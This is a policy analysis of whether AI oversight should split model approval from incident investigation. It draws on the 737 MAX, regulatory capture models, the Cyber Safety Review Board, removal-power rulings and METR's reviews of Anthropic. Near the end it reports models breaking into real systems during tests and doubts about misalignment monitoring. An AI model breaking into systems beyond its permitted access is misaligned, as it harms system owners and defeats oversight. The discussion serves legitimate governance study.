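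The FAA commissioned the broadest technical review itself. In June 2019 it asked a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification of the flight controls, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). A former NTSB chairman led the panel, which sent its report to Bahrami. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel found the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees doing work for the FAA. The panel also thought the FAA had assigned too few specialists, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

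An approver can therefore commission harsh criticism of itself if outsiders write the report and the public will see it. But the FAA chose the panel's subject, which was the certification of the flight controls and not the decision to keep the aircraft flying after the Lion Air crash.

The House committee investigated that decision. Its staff collected about 600,000 pages of records, conducted two dozen interviews and made the December risk estimate public a year after the FAA produced it. But the FAA refused to hand over its draft review of MCAS and let them read it only remotely, 14 months after the second crash. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the final report and blamed regulatory capture, while Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The committee's two leading Republicans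 on aviation had argued earlier that the FAA had followed its process but needed to re-examine its assumptions, AJOT reported. Both parties accepted that the assumptions had been poor and disagreed mostly about blame.

The inspector general later uncovered the engineers' recommendation to ground the aircraft. That office is in the same department as the FAA but does not answer to it. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed one of the inspector general's reviews. The December estimate also prompted a National Academies review, but the FAA declined to discuss the estimate with the review panel, according to The Columbian.

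The accident investigators best explained why the aircraft crashed, but it took people with the power to demand internal emails and memos to best explain why it was still flying. A new investigator of AI incidents could easily be limited to explaining what caused an incident. If Congress also wanted it to examine the approver's decisions after an incident, the investigator would need a right to see internal risk estimates and drafts.

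The MAX case also shows a limit to separation, because aviation already had independent investigators in 2018. Indonesian investigators, with the NTSB's help, worked on the Lion Air crash throughout the 19 weeks. But neither could order the FAA to ground the aircraft, and their main conclusions came after the second crash.

### The 2020 law and later oversight

The FAA spent 20 months reviewing the MAX before letting it fly again in November 2020. It checked the design changes itself instead of delegating the checks to Boeing's staff, according to HSToday. But Senate investigators found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

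In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including software that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot. The FAA approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and a manager who interferes with that employee's work can be fined. Congress also told the FAA to review its assumptions about pilots and hire more specialists.

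The law mainly addressed what the FAA knew before approval and how independent it was of Boeing. It left the FAA to decide whether an aircraft it had approved should stay in service after a crash. In 2023 the inspector general was still asking the agency to write down how it makes those decisions.

On January 5, 2024, a panel filling an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The FAA grounded other aircraft with the same kind of panel the next day, according to the Department of Transportation. It acted much faster than in 2019, but the decision was also easier. The hole was plainly visible, and the fault was probably in how Boeing had assembled the aircraft, so the FAA didn't have to question a design it had approved.

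Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's poor training, guidance and oversight. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* also lists the FAA's ineffective surveillance of the company as a contributing factor. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* describes the problems at Boeing that the FAA had failed to deal with as "repetitive and systemic".

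DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) had reached a similar view, calling those processes "not effective". These findings show that the FAA's supervision of Boeing remained weak after the reforms, but they are less useful for judging the 2020 law, which dealt mostly with design approval and not factory inspections. The NTSB also found that Boeing and the FAA had improved since the accident, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025).

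A less famous problem is a more direct test of how the FAA now treats its own approvals. In 2023, birds struck the engines of two MAX aircraft and triggered a device meant to protect a damaged engine from vibration. The device released oil, and smoke filled the cabin on one flight and the cockpit on the other. The FAA's accident investigators wanted airlines to change their take-off procedures until Boeing and the engine maker had a permanent fix. The agency's review board declined because it thought the change might add to pilots' workload and create new dangers.

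In April 2026 the inspector general found that the board had followed FAA policy but had not addressed all of the investigators' concerns, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. The investigators thought the agency's risk method relied too heavily on human judgement and might not be cautious enough, a criticism similar to that of the 2018 estimate. The manufacturers expected to finish installing the fix in mid-2028. Nobody had reported another activation by January 2026, so the board may have been right. But the FAA had again kept the final decision with a board that did not have to answer its own investigators' objections.

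The FAA is again delegating more work to Boeing. In July 2026 it restored the company's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft after an eight-month review (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). In November the inspector general opened another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

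### Keeping an AI model in service after a first incident

The MAX case shows that an approver can have a written estimate of 15 fatal accidents and still leave a product in service, without anyone outside the agency seeing the estimate. One case can't show how often approvers protect their own decisions, and self-review bias is only one plausible cause of the FAA's delay. Boeing also withheld evidence, the FAA demanded a lot of data before acting, and the agency's leaders had reasons to avoid hurting the company.

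The assumption about pilots closely resembles one in AI, where developers often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. In the invented case, the electricity distributor was supposed to have an engineer confirm each change. After September, the approver might decide that the model could keep doing long jobs as long as customers left the confirmation step switched on. That would be reasonable only if engineers usually noticed the error. The approver could test this within days by giving engineers recorded jobs that contained the error, which would be cheaper than putting hundreds of pilots through a simulator.

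The approver could also rerun the failed job at once, so it would have less excuse than the FAA for waiting for more data. Waiting could do more damage, too. Boeing took about five months to add nearly 150 aircraft to the MAX fleet, but an AI developer could gain that many customers in an afternoon, and every copy of the model would have the same fault.

An AI law could require an approver that keeps a model in service after a serious incident to send its decision and risk estimate to an outside reviewer within a few days. In December 2018, such a reviewer might have asked why the FAA expected 99 crews in 100 to succeed when one of the two known crews had crashed. Aviation has no such quick procedure, since only certificate holders can use the NTSB's emergency appeals.

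The reviewer would not need the power to withdraw the model. An outsider with that power might act sooner but withdraw more models that are safe. The Commerce Department had no formal approval to defend when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, and it acted on evidence that the company disputed, much as China grounded the MAX before anyone had compared the flight data. China turned out to be right about the aircraft, but a reviewer who acts that early will sometimes be wrong.

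## Whether separation reduces capture

The House committee's Democratic staff blamed capture for the FAA's handling of the 737 MAX. A captured official may know that a product is dangerous and keep quiet in return for some benefit, which is different from defending an old decision out of pride. In theory, a second body makes such silence harder to secure, although the advantage can be small. Recent experience in the United States also raises doubts about whether a second body could stay independent.

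### The firm's hidden effort

In the economic model by Hiriart and colleagues, a firm's product might hurt other people. The firm can take care or not, and outsiders can't see whether it does. In the invented case, taking care might mean testing the AI model on week-long jobs before selling it.

The government wants the firm to take care, so it offers a reward only if no accident happens. The reward could be money, a good reputation, or easier treatment for the firm's next product. The government can't fine the firm after an accident, because the firm is assumed to have only some hidden money left, which nobody can seize but which the firm can use for bribes.

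The government can also send an inspector before any accident. An inspection sometimes reveals whether the firm took care. If it didn't, the firm loses its reward even if nothing goes wrong later. The smallest reward that makes care worthwhile is:

t = ψ / (Δπ + π0·p·ε)

Here t is the reward and ψ is the firm's cost of taking care. The chance of avoiding an accident is π1 with care and π0 without it, and Δπ is the difference. An inspection happens with probability p and reveals what the firm did with probability ε.

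Suppose care costs a firm $3 million and raises its chance of avoiding an accident from 0.80 to 0.95. Without inspections, the reward for avoiding an accident has to be at least $20 million (3 / 0.15), or the firm does better by skipping the care. At $20 million, the firm expects to net $16 million whether it takes care (0.95 × 20 − 3) or not (0.80 × 20).

If the inspector visits 40 per cent of the time and half of the visits succeed, a careless firm gets caught one time in five, and the necessary reward falls to 3 / (0.15 + 0.16), or about $9.7 million. Inspection saves the government a lot of money, but it also lets the inspector take bribes. A careless firm caught by the inspector stands to lose an expected 0.80 × 9.7, or about $7.7 million, so it would pay up to that much for silence.

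### Why two monitors are harder to buy

Hiriart and colleagues use "bribe" broadly to cover cash, the promise of a job in the industry, and campaign contributions to politicians who influence how the government monitors the firm. A bribe loses some of its value because both sides have to hide it. They assume that larger bribes lose a larger share. For example, a consulting fee of several million dollars for a retired inspector would attract questions that a modest fee would not.

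Suppose a bribe of size τ loses τ²/40 in transfer. A single bribe of 8 loses 1.6, so the official receives 6.4. Two bribes of 4 lose 0.4 each, or 0.8 together, so the official receives 7.2. The firm therefore gets more for its money by spreading the payments out.

If a single body both inspects a firm and investigates its accidents, the firm can pay a bribe whether or not an accident happens, since the official who would run the inquiry has already agreed to keep quiet. A separate investigator might uncover the bribe along with the firm's carelessness. The firm and the inspector then can't count on a payment after an accident, so the firm has to offer more when nothing goes wrong, and more of the money is wasted.

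In the example above, suppose a separate investigator examines every accident and succeeds half the time. A careless firm has an accident one time in five, so its chance of exposure is one in ten. To spend the same $7.7 million on average, it would have to offer $8.6 million in each of the other nine cases.

Nobody takes a bribe in this model because the government rewards the inspector for reporting carelessness, and the reward is more than the firm can afford to offer for silence. Like the bribes, the reward can take forms other than money, such as a better chance of promotion. Separation reduces the reward needed to keep the inspector honest.

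With these numbers, though, separation isn't much cheaper. The government would have to offer a combined body about $6.24 million for reporting a careless firm, and a separate inspector about $6.08 million, a saving of less than 3 per cent. Even if the investigator always succeeded, the saving would be only about 6 per cent. Other numbers would give other results, but the proof that separation is better doesn't show that it is much better. Hiriart and colleagues also acknowledge that a new agency has set-up costs, which could exceed the gain.

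If the monitors are honest, the two designs are equivalent in the model, because honest officials report what they find without extra pay. The government wouldn't even investigate accidents, since it has nothing left to take from the firm afterwards. This result is odd because investigations also teach lessons, which the model leaves out. It treats the investigator mainly as a way of discouraging bribery. The two designs are therefore equally good at making firms take care, but they might still differ in how well investigators explain an accident, such as why an AI system sent power down the wrong line.

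### How much depends on the assumptions

The main result assumes that the firm and the inspector expect the investigator to be honest. Hiriart and colleagues also consider a firm that plans to bribe both. The government then has to pay the investigator more too, which cancels the saving in the example above. Separation saves money again if the inspector visits twice as often. A second body may therefore be a poor remedy for a weak approver, since it helps most when the approver already inspects often.

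The model also assumes that the inspector and the investigator won't make deals with each other, because such deals would cost too much or be too easy to detect. That seems reasonable for cash payments but less so for career incentives. Staff at both bodies might hope to work for the same few AI developers, which would give them a reason to be lenient even without a deal.

A larger difficulty is detecting earlier bribes. In the model, a successful investigation by a separate body automatically reveals them. In reality, someone investigating the accident that burned the workers would look at the AI system's logs, which wouldn't show that an official at the approver had discussed a job with the developer in February. To find that out, the investigator would need officials' emails and employment records, much as the House committee needed the FAA's internal papers. Some promises would be unspoken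 and leave no record. For example, an official may be lenient because earlier lenient officials tended to get good jobs.

The case for separation may also be stronger than it appears in the model, which leaves out self-review bias. A separate investigator could reduce that bias even if no one had been offered a job.

Hiriart and colleagues assume that whoever sets the monitors' rewards wants what is best for society. But if a developer has won over the politicians who decide budgets and promotions, those politicians may reward silence at both agencies.

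Hiriart and colleagues expect separation to be most worthwhile where monitoring is cheap and routine, as in transport, or where firms need strong incentives to take care, as in nuclear power. Frontier AI firms may also need strong incentives, but tests of their systems are not yet routine. An approver that is still inventing its tests may gain more from better inspections than from a second body to judge harms.

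### Other theories about dividing officials

Hiriart and colleagues contrast their model with Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort's 1999 model, in which each regulator learns something different about the firm. A regulator bargaining over a bribe doesn't know what the other regulator has found, so the regulator and the firm find it harder to agree on an amount, and some deals fail. This mechanism doesn't require an investigator who can detect old bribes.

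Using separation to reduce capture, however, requires the regulators to keep their findings from each other, which conflicts with the best argument for a single agency. If the approver could not learn about the July near misses until the investigator finished, bribery might be harder, but the workers would be no safer. A government could compromise by having the two bodies share evidence about the product immediately but keep their deliberations private.

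Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's 1993 paper *Corruption* raises the contrary worry that dividing authority could increase bribery. If a firm needs permission from several officials, each may demand a bribe without caring how much the others charge. Suppose 12 firms would apply for a free permit, and one fewer would apply for each $1,000 in bribes. A single corrupt official would make the most money by charging $6,000, and six firms would apply. Two corrupt officials who both had to approve the permit, and who set their bribes separately, would each charge $4,000. The total would rise to $8,000, and only four firms would apply.

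This problem depends on both officials being able to block the firm. It would be serious if two AI agencies each had to license a model. An investigator who can only publish findings has less to sell, but could still threaten a developer with an embarrassing report. Hiriart and colleagues add that Shleifer and Vishny took the money at stake as given and didn't consider how a government might respond, for example by changing officials' pay.

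### An experiment with pollution auditors

There is some evidence that a second check makes inspectors more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*.

Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

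Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the repeat visits and how much from ending the plants' control over hiring and pay. Several AI bills propose that developers hire private verifiers, much as the plants hired their auditors in the old system. For those bills, changing who picks and pays the verifier may be more urgent than adding an investigator.

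The repeat visits were also much more frequent than AI accidents are likely to be. An auditor in Gujarat knew that an engineer might repeat the visit within weeks. An official who approved a weak model might go years without a serious accident that led to an investigation. An investigator who also rechecked a random sample of approvals would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

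The closest American precedent for an AI investigator is the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 after Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to enter government networks. The board began work in February 2022 with 15 members. Some were senior officials from agencies such as the NSA, and others came from companies such as Google and the security firm Palo Alto Networks. A Department of Homeland Security official chaired it.

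The board's industry members had expertise that the government lacked, but they also had conflicts of interest. Members with a conflict recused themselves from the review. In 2023, the board began to examine how hackers linked to China had read email accounts that Microsoft hosted for the State and Commerce departments. Heather Adkins, the deputy chair, recused herself because she was a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft.

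In its April 2024 report, the board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. The hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge access to the accounts, and it was the State Department, a customer, that noticed. Microsoft's public explanation of how the hackers got the key was wrong, and the company corrected it only after the board asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft's president later told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report.

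The board had no subpoena power and many of its members came from the industry, yet it criticised Microsoft, one of the world's most powerful companies. That is encouraging, but members who worked for Microsoft's rivals had little to lose from a harsh report about it. A better test would have been a review of a practice that all the industry members' companies shared.

The board did less well at examining the government. Biden's order had told it to start with the SolarWinds attack, but it reviewed a flaw in a widely used piece of free software instead. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the board had never carried out the SolarWinds review. The hackers had entered the Department of Homeland Security's networks, so a full inquiry would have had to examine the chairman's department. The department said that others had already studied the attack closely. That may be true, but an independent board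 could have skipped the review for that reason without arousing suspicion.

On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. Biden had created the board by executive order, so no law protected its members. They were investigating how another group of Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies, and the dismissals ended the inquiry before they could report. There is no good evidence that the telephone companies asked for this, and the order covered many committees. But it shows that dismissing a board's members can end an investigation without anyone having to influence its findings.

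### The transportation board's dismissed members

The National Transportation Safety Board had legal protection, but Trump still dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. A short email from the White House ended Brown's appointment immediately and gave no reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. The board had nearly 1,250 active cases at the time, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

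The Senate voted 50 to 45 in February 2026 to give Brown's seat on the NTSB to John DeLeeuw, a pilot and American Airlines executive (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat*, 2026). His airline knowledge is useful to an accident board and doesn't prove bias, but the board might have to investigate the company he came from.

By March, Trump had also removed Todd Inman, a Republican. Fortune (2026) noted that this left two members from each party and let the president choose a third Republican. Then the new vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced his retirement. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that the board would have three of its five members unless a new member took office by October 2. The law requires at least three members for the board to do business, so one more departure would have stopped it from adopting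 reports.

None of this shows that the board has softened a finding about an airline or the FAA, and the staff who do most of its investigating stayed. But a member who wants to criticise a decision the president supports now has an obvious reason to be cautious.

### What Trump v. Slaughter means for a new board

The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended the legal protection on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. The law let presidents remove commissioners only for cause, and the Court had upheld that rule in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. In *Slaughter*, it overruled that decision six to three.

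The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who use it. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that, under the Court's ruling, executive power includes issuing rules for private parties, judging cases inside an agency and suing on the government's behalf. An AI approver that could license models or fine developers would almost certainly be using executive power, so the president could dismiss its head at will, whatever Congress wrote in the law.

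Limiting a new AI board to investigations and recommendations might not protect its independence. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the majority acknowledged that not every office Congress creates has executive power, but its examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of its distinct history, which no new AI board could share.

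Brown's case then tested how the ruling applied to accident investigators. On October 31, Dabney Friedrich, a federal judge in Washington, held that members of the transportation board wield executive power and that Congress could not protect them from removal, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. Higher courts might disagree with this trial court decision. The transportation board also judges pilots' appeals, so a purely investigative board could argue that its job is different.

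A related case concerns two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board whom Trump dismissed without cause. The board reviews and advises on government surveillance but can't punish anyone. James (2026) notes in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the outcome could affect other agencies. The case may be a better guide to the future of an AI investigator than the Federal Trade Commission's case was, because the board mainly examines what the government does.

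An AI board would be more useful if it could force developers to hand over evidence, since it might otherwise have much less to investigate with. But that power would also make it look more like an agency that enforces the law against private companies, which might weaken its claim to independence.

Senator Markey's proposed board would resemble the transportation board. If Judge Friedrich is right, the president could dismiss all the new board's members, along with the heads of the agencies that tested the model. The board and the testers would still not answer to each other, but both would answer to the president. This separation might be enough protection against an ordinary developer, but it would be much weaker if the president had personally backed a model's release.

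### How Congress could still protect an investigator

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members before a board can act, or more than a bare majority for a decision. If a board had three members from the president's party and two from the other, a rule requiring four votes would mean that no decision could pass without at least one vote from the other party. But such rules can also stop a board from acting at all, so a president who wanted no report on an accident might leave seats empty.

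Congress could instead put the investigator in the legislative branch. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as saying that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office already works this way, and its head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. An AI investigator there could examine a federal test and publish its findings, as the office did with the FDA's handling of drug safety.

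An investigator within Congress couldn't suspend a model or fine anyone, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not use executive power. That limit wouldn't matter much if the investigator only explained accidents. But it would depend on Congress for money, and developers can give money to members' campaigns, so moving it there would change who could put pressure on it.

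Judges in the ordinary federal courts keep their protection from dismissal because the Constitution gives them tenure. This strengthens the case for having courts decide punishment and compensation. Protection for an agency's own judges is less certain, and the majority in *Slaughter* left open whether judges on specialised courts such as the Tax Court are protected. The president can't dismiss state officials either, so state incident-reporting offices could be a useful check on federal agencies, though few could investigate a frontier model alone.

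### How AI companies influence policy

Most evidence about AI companies' influence is about what the law will say, with much less about whether officials go easy on a particular model. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reached the agenda, 13 described lobbying and other advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control over information. The experts mostly worried that the result would be weak regulation or none. The study recorded the impressions of a small group and didn't measure whether companies had changed any particular decision.

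Companies are spending more to influence AI policy, but they don't all want the same thing. OpenSecrets, which tracks lobbying in the United States, counted 458 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period. In 2025, investors and technology executives started Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports more regulation.

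California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have created a new state office to oversee frontier models and allowed the attorney general to act before any harm occurred. In July, Anthropic asked legislators to drop the office and narrow the attorney general's power to act before harm. They did both in August. The governor vetoed the bill in September, after OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. Anthropic had helped to remove its own potential regulator, but this doesn't prove capture. Legislators may have been convinced by the reasons Anthropic gave publicly, which included doubts about whether a new office would have the necessary expertise.

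The movement of people between governments and companies is closer to what Hiriart and colleagues have in mind. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, later became an adviser to Mistral, a French AI developer, and argued publicly against strict European rules for models like Mistral's. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, but the final AI Act kept binding duties. Mistral was founded in 2023, after O had left office, and there is no evidence that he did it any favour as minister in return for a job. But officials who see colleagues make such moves may think about their own prospects.

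AI companies also lose some policy fights. California legislators removed SB 813's legal protection for certified developers, and the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 over the company's objections. Anthropic's experience suggests that politicians may be as likely as developers to use an AI agency for their own purposes. A developer that needs the president's goodwill for its next launch may also be reluctant to complain publicly about such interference.

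Separating the approver from the investigator does little to protect either from lobbying, because the same legislators write the rules for both. If developers persuaded Congress to limit an approver to one-hour tests, they could also persuade it to deny the investigator access to the government's test records. Separation is better suited to stopping one firm from buying silence about one product.

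Congress could make that kind of bargain harder under either design by barring officials from working for a developer they had recently tested or investigated. In the model's terms, the ban raises the cost of bribing an official with a job. But people who can test frontier models have few other employers to choose from, so a long ban might deter them from joining the government.

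## Whether a second body would have the experts, access and influence it needs

A separate AI investigator would have to compete with developers and government testers for a small group of experts. It would need evidence that developers and testers hold, and at the end of an inquiry it could only give them advice. People who favour a single agency think a second body would be too weak to justify its cost.

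### Staff and pay

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the largest government teams that test frontier models. In 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American testing centre, CAISI, for fiscal 2026, about what its forerunner had two years earlier. If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

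The National Transportation Safety Board has about 400 employees and an annual budget of around $140 million, but it covers railways, roads, ships and pipelines as well as aircraft. An AI board would have fewer accidents to investigate and could probably be smaller, but it might then be too small to remain viable. Kato and colleagues had the same concern about a separate nuclear board.

Pay makes recruitment harder. Most American civil servants on the main federal pay scale can't earn more than about $200,000 a year. The British institute has advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. Anthropic's advertised salaries for research engineers have commonly started above $300,000, not counting shares. Some people accept the lower salary because they want to do public work, and the British institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. But an investigator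 that relied on such people could lose several of them at once when a developer started hiring.

The same people also move between developers, evaluators and government. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on making models do what people intend, then founded the organisation whose testing team became METR, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's institute. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move is evidence of favours, and a board that rejected everyone with a similar history would turn away many of the people best able to understand a model's failure.

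### When most of the experts have a conflict

Suppose 60 people in a country are qualified to investigate a frontier model, but 40 of them have worked on its approval or for its developer. That leaves 20 without a conflict of interest. If the model is involved in three serious incidents within a few weeks, and each inquiry needs eight people, the board needs 24 investigators. Even if all 20 agreed to serve, the board could staff two inquiries and only half of the third.

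The board could postpone the third inquiry, but other customers would still be using the model. It could also readmit people some years after they left the developer or the approver. If ten of the 40 had left long enough ago, the board would have 30 people to choose from. The strictness of the rule can therefore determine whether the board has enough investigators.

The shortage would be less severe if the incidents involved three different developers, because someone who used to work for one could investigate another. But that person may still own shares in a rival of the developer under investigation, which is a different conflict of interest. Google's Heather Adkins recused herself from the Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry into Microsoft for a similar reason.

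These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a good count of the people who could do this work. Engineers from other fields could learn some of it. An inquiry into the workers' burns would also need people who understand power lines and control rooms, and few of them would have ties to an AI developer.

### How aviation borrows experts

The transportation board relies on specialists from the manufacturers, airlines, unions and the FAA, which take part in its inquiries as parties, rather than trying to employ an expert on every aircraft.

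After several major crashes in the 1990s, the board's chairman, Jim Hall, asked the research organisation RAND to examine whether the board could still handle such investigations. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) found that recent accidents had stretched the board's resources to the limit, that its investigators were overworked, and that it made too little use of experts in universities and government laboratories.

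RAND objected to the party system mainly because the companies best able to help were also the ones victims were most likely to sue. An engineer from the manufacturer might answer every question honestly but never mention a test nobody had asked about. Families suspected the companies of using the inquiry to prepare their defence, and that suspicion could damage confidence in the findings even if it was wrong.

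Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) recommended keeping the party system and strengthening it with more help from independent experts. They also recommended better training and a broader statement of what had caused each accident. Broader statements would matter for AI too, because parties have more reason to fight over a single cause than over a list that includes everyone's mistakes.

The NTSB tries to control the conflict with a form that each party's representative signs. The representative certifies that they are there to help the safety inquiry, not to prepare for litigation. They also promise that their organisation won't claim privilege in a lawsuit over information it received through the inquiry. But an engineer who signs the form will still remember what they learned and may still worry about their employer.

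The board can also punish a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from the Alaska Airlines inquiry after the company discussed the investigation with reporters. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal California crash involving Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, because Tesla had published its own account of what the driver did. Tesla said it had chosen to leave. The board finished both inquiries, but excluding a company makes an investigation harder when the investigators need its engineers.

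In the invented case, the parties would include the developer, the electricity distributor and the approver. Their disputes might help the board, because the distributor would want investigators to find the near misses the developer had hidden, and the developer would want them to find that the distributor had switched off the confirmation step. Both would be less keen to criticise the January tests, because they might want to say in court that they had relied on a licensed model. The workers' union would have no such reason to hold back, so the board should probably admit it too.

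### The evidence an AI investigator needs

The board would have to collect evidence from several organisations, and each piece would answer a different question.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it could show in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the job | The distributor, the developer or both | When the model lost track of the live lines |
| The exact version of the model, with its instructions, tools and settings | The developer, with some settings at the distributor | Whether the same job fails again |
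| The model's weights, the numbers that training produces | The developer | What was happening inside the model when it made the mistake |
| Incident reports and internal messages | The developer | Who knew about the July near misses |
| Test plans, results and drafts | The approver | Why nobody tried a job longer than an hour |

The logs can be hard to obtain even when nobody wants to hide them. Some business customers arrange for the developer to keep no record of how they use its model. If the distributor had such an arrangement and deleted its own copies each month, the logs might be gone before anyone asked for them.

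Investigators don't always need a copy of the weights. They could rerun the four-day job on the developer's computers, which would be safer than moving files that a foreign government or a competitor would like to steal. But they would have to be sure the developer was running the September model and not a repaired one. The approver could record a digital fingerprint of the weights when it issued the licence, so investigators could check that the files matched.

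Finding the right logs may be the largest job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, employees found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January.

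Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which the company reviewed using its model Claude. It found no further incidents as serious as the first four. At one transcript a minute, an eight-person inquiry would need almost ten working years to read those 9.2 million. A body investigating AI incidents would therefore need a lot of computing power and a model to do most of the reading, preferably one made by a company other than the one under investigation.

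The fourth incident is also modest evidence for outside review. METR didn't find it, but Anthropic might not have found it when it did if the company hadn't been preparing evidence for someone else. The incident also shows how much an investigator depends on the developer to know which records exist, since a subpoena for the original 141,000 transcripts would have missed the break-in.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

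METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 are the best available test of what outsiders can learn about a frontier developer. They examined future risks rather than a particular accident, but METR needed many of the records an accident investigator would want.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR said it would probably have disagreed without that other evidence.

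In October, METR published a short review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on whether its models might act against their users' or the company's intentions in high-stakes work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

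The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. But they thought the risk was low mostly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

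After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public report alone suggested. But all of METR's evidence came from a document that Anthropic had written, so the company still chose what METR saw.

METR was already getting more access by then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported that the six-member team had company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic couldn't veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

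With this access, METR disagreed with Anthropic more sharply. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company has an obvious reason to decide that it hasn't reached its own warning level, so a second opinion is particularly valuable on this question.

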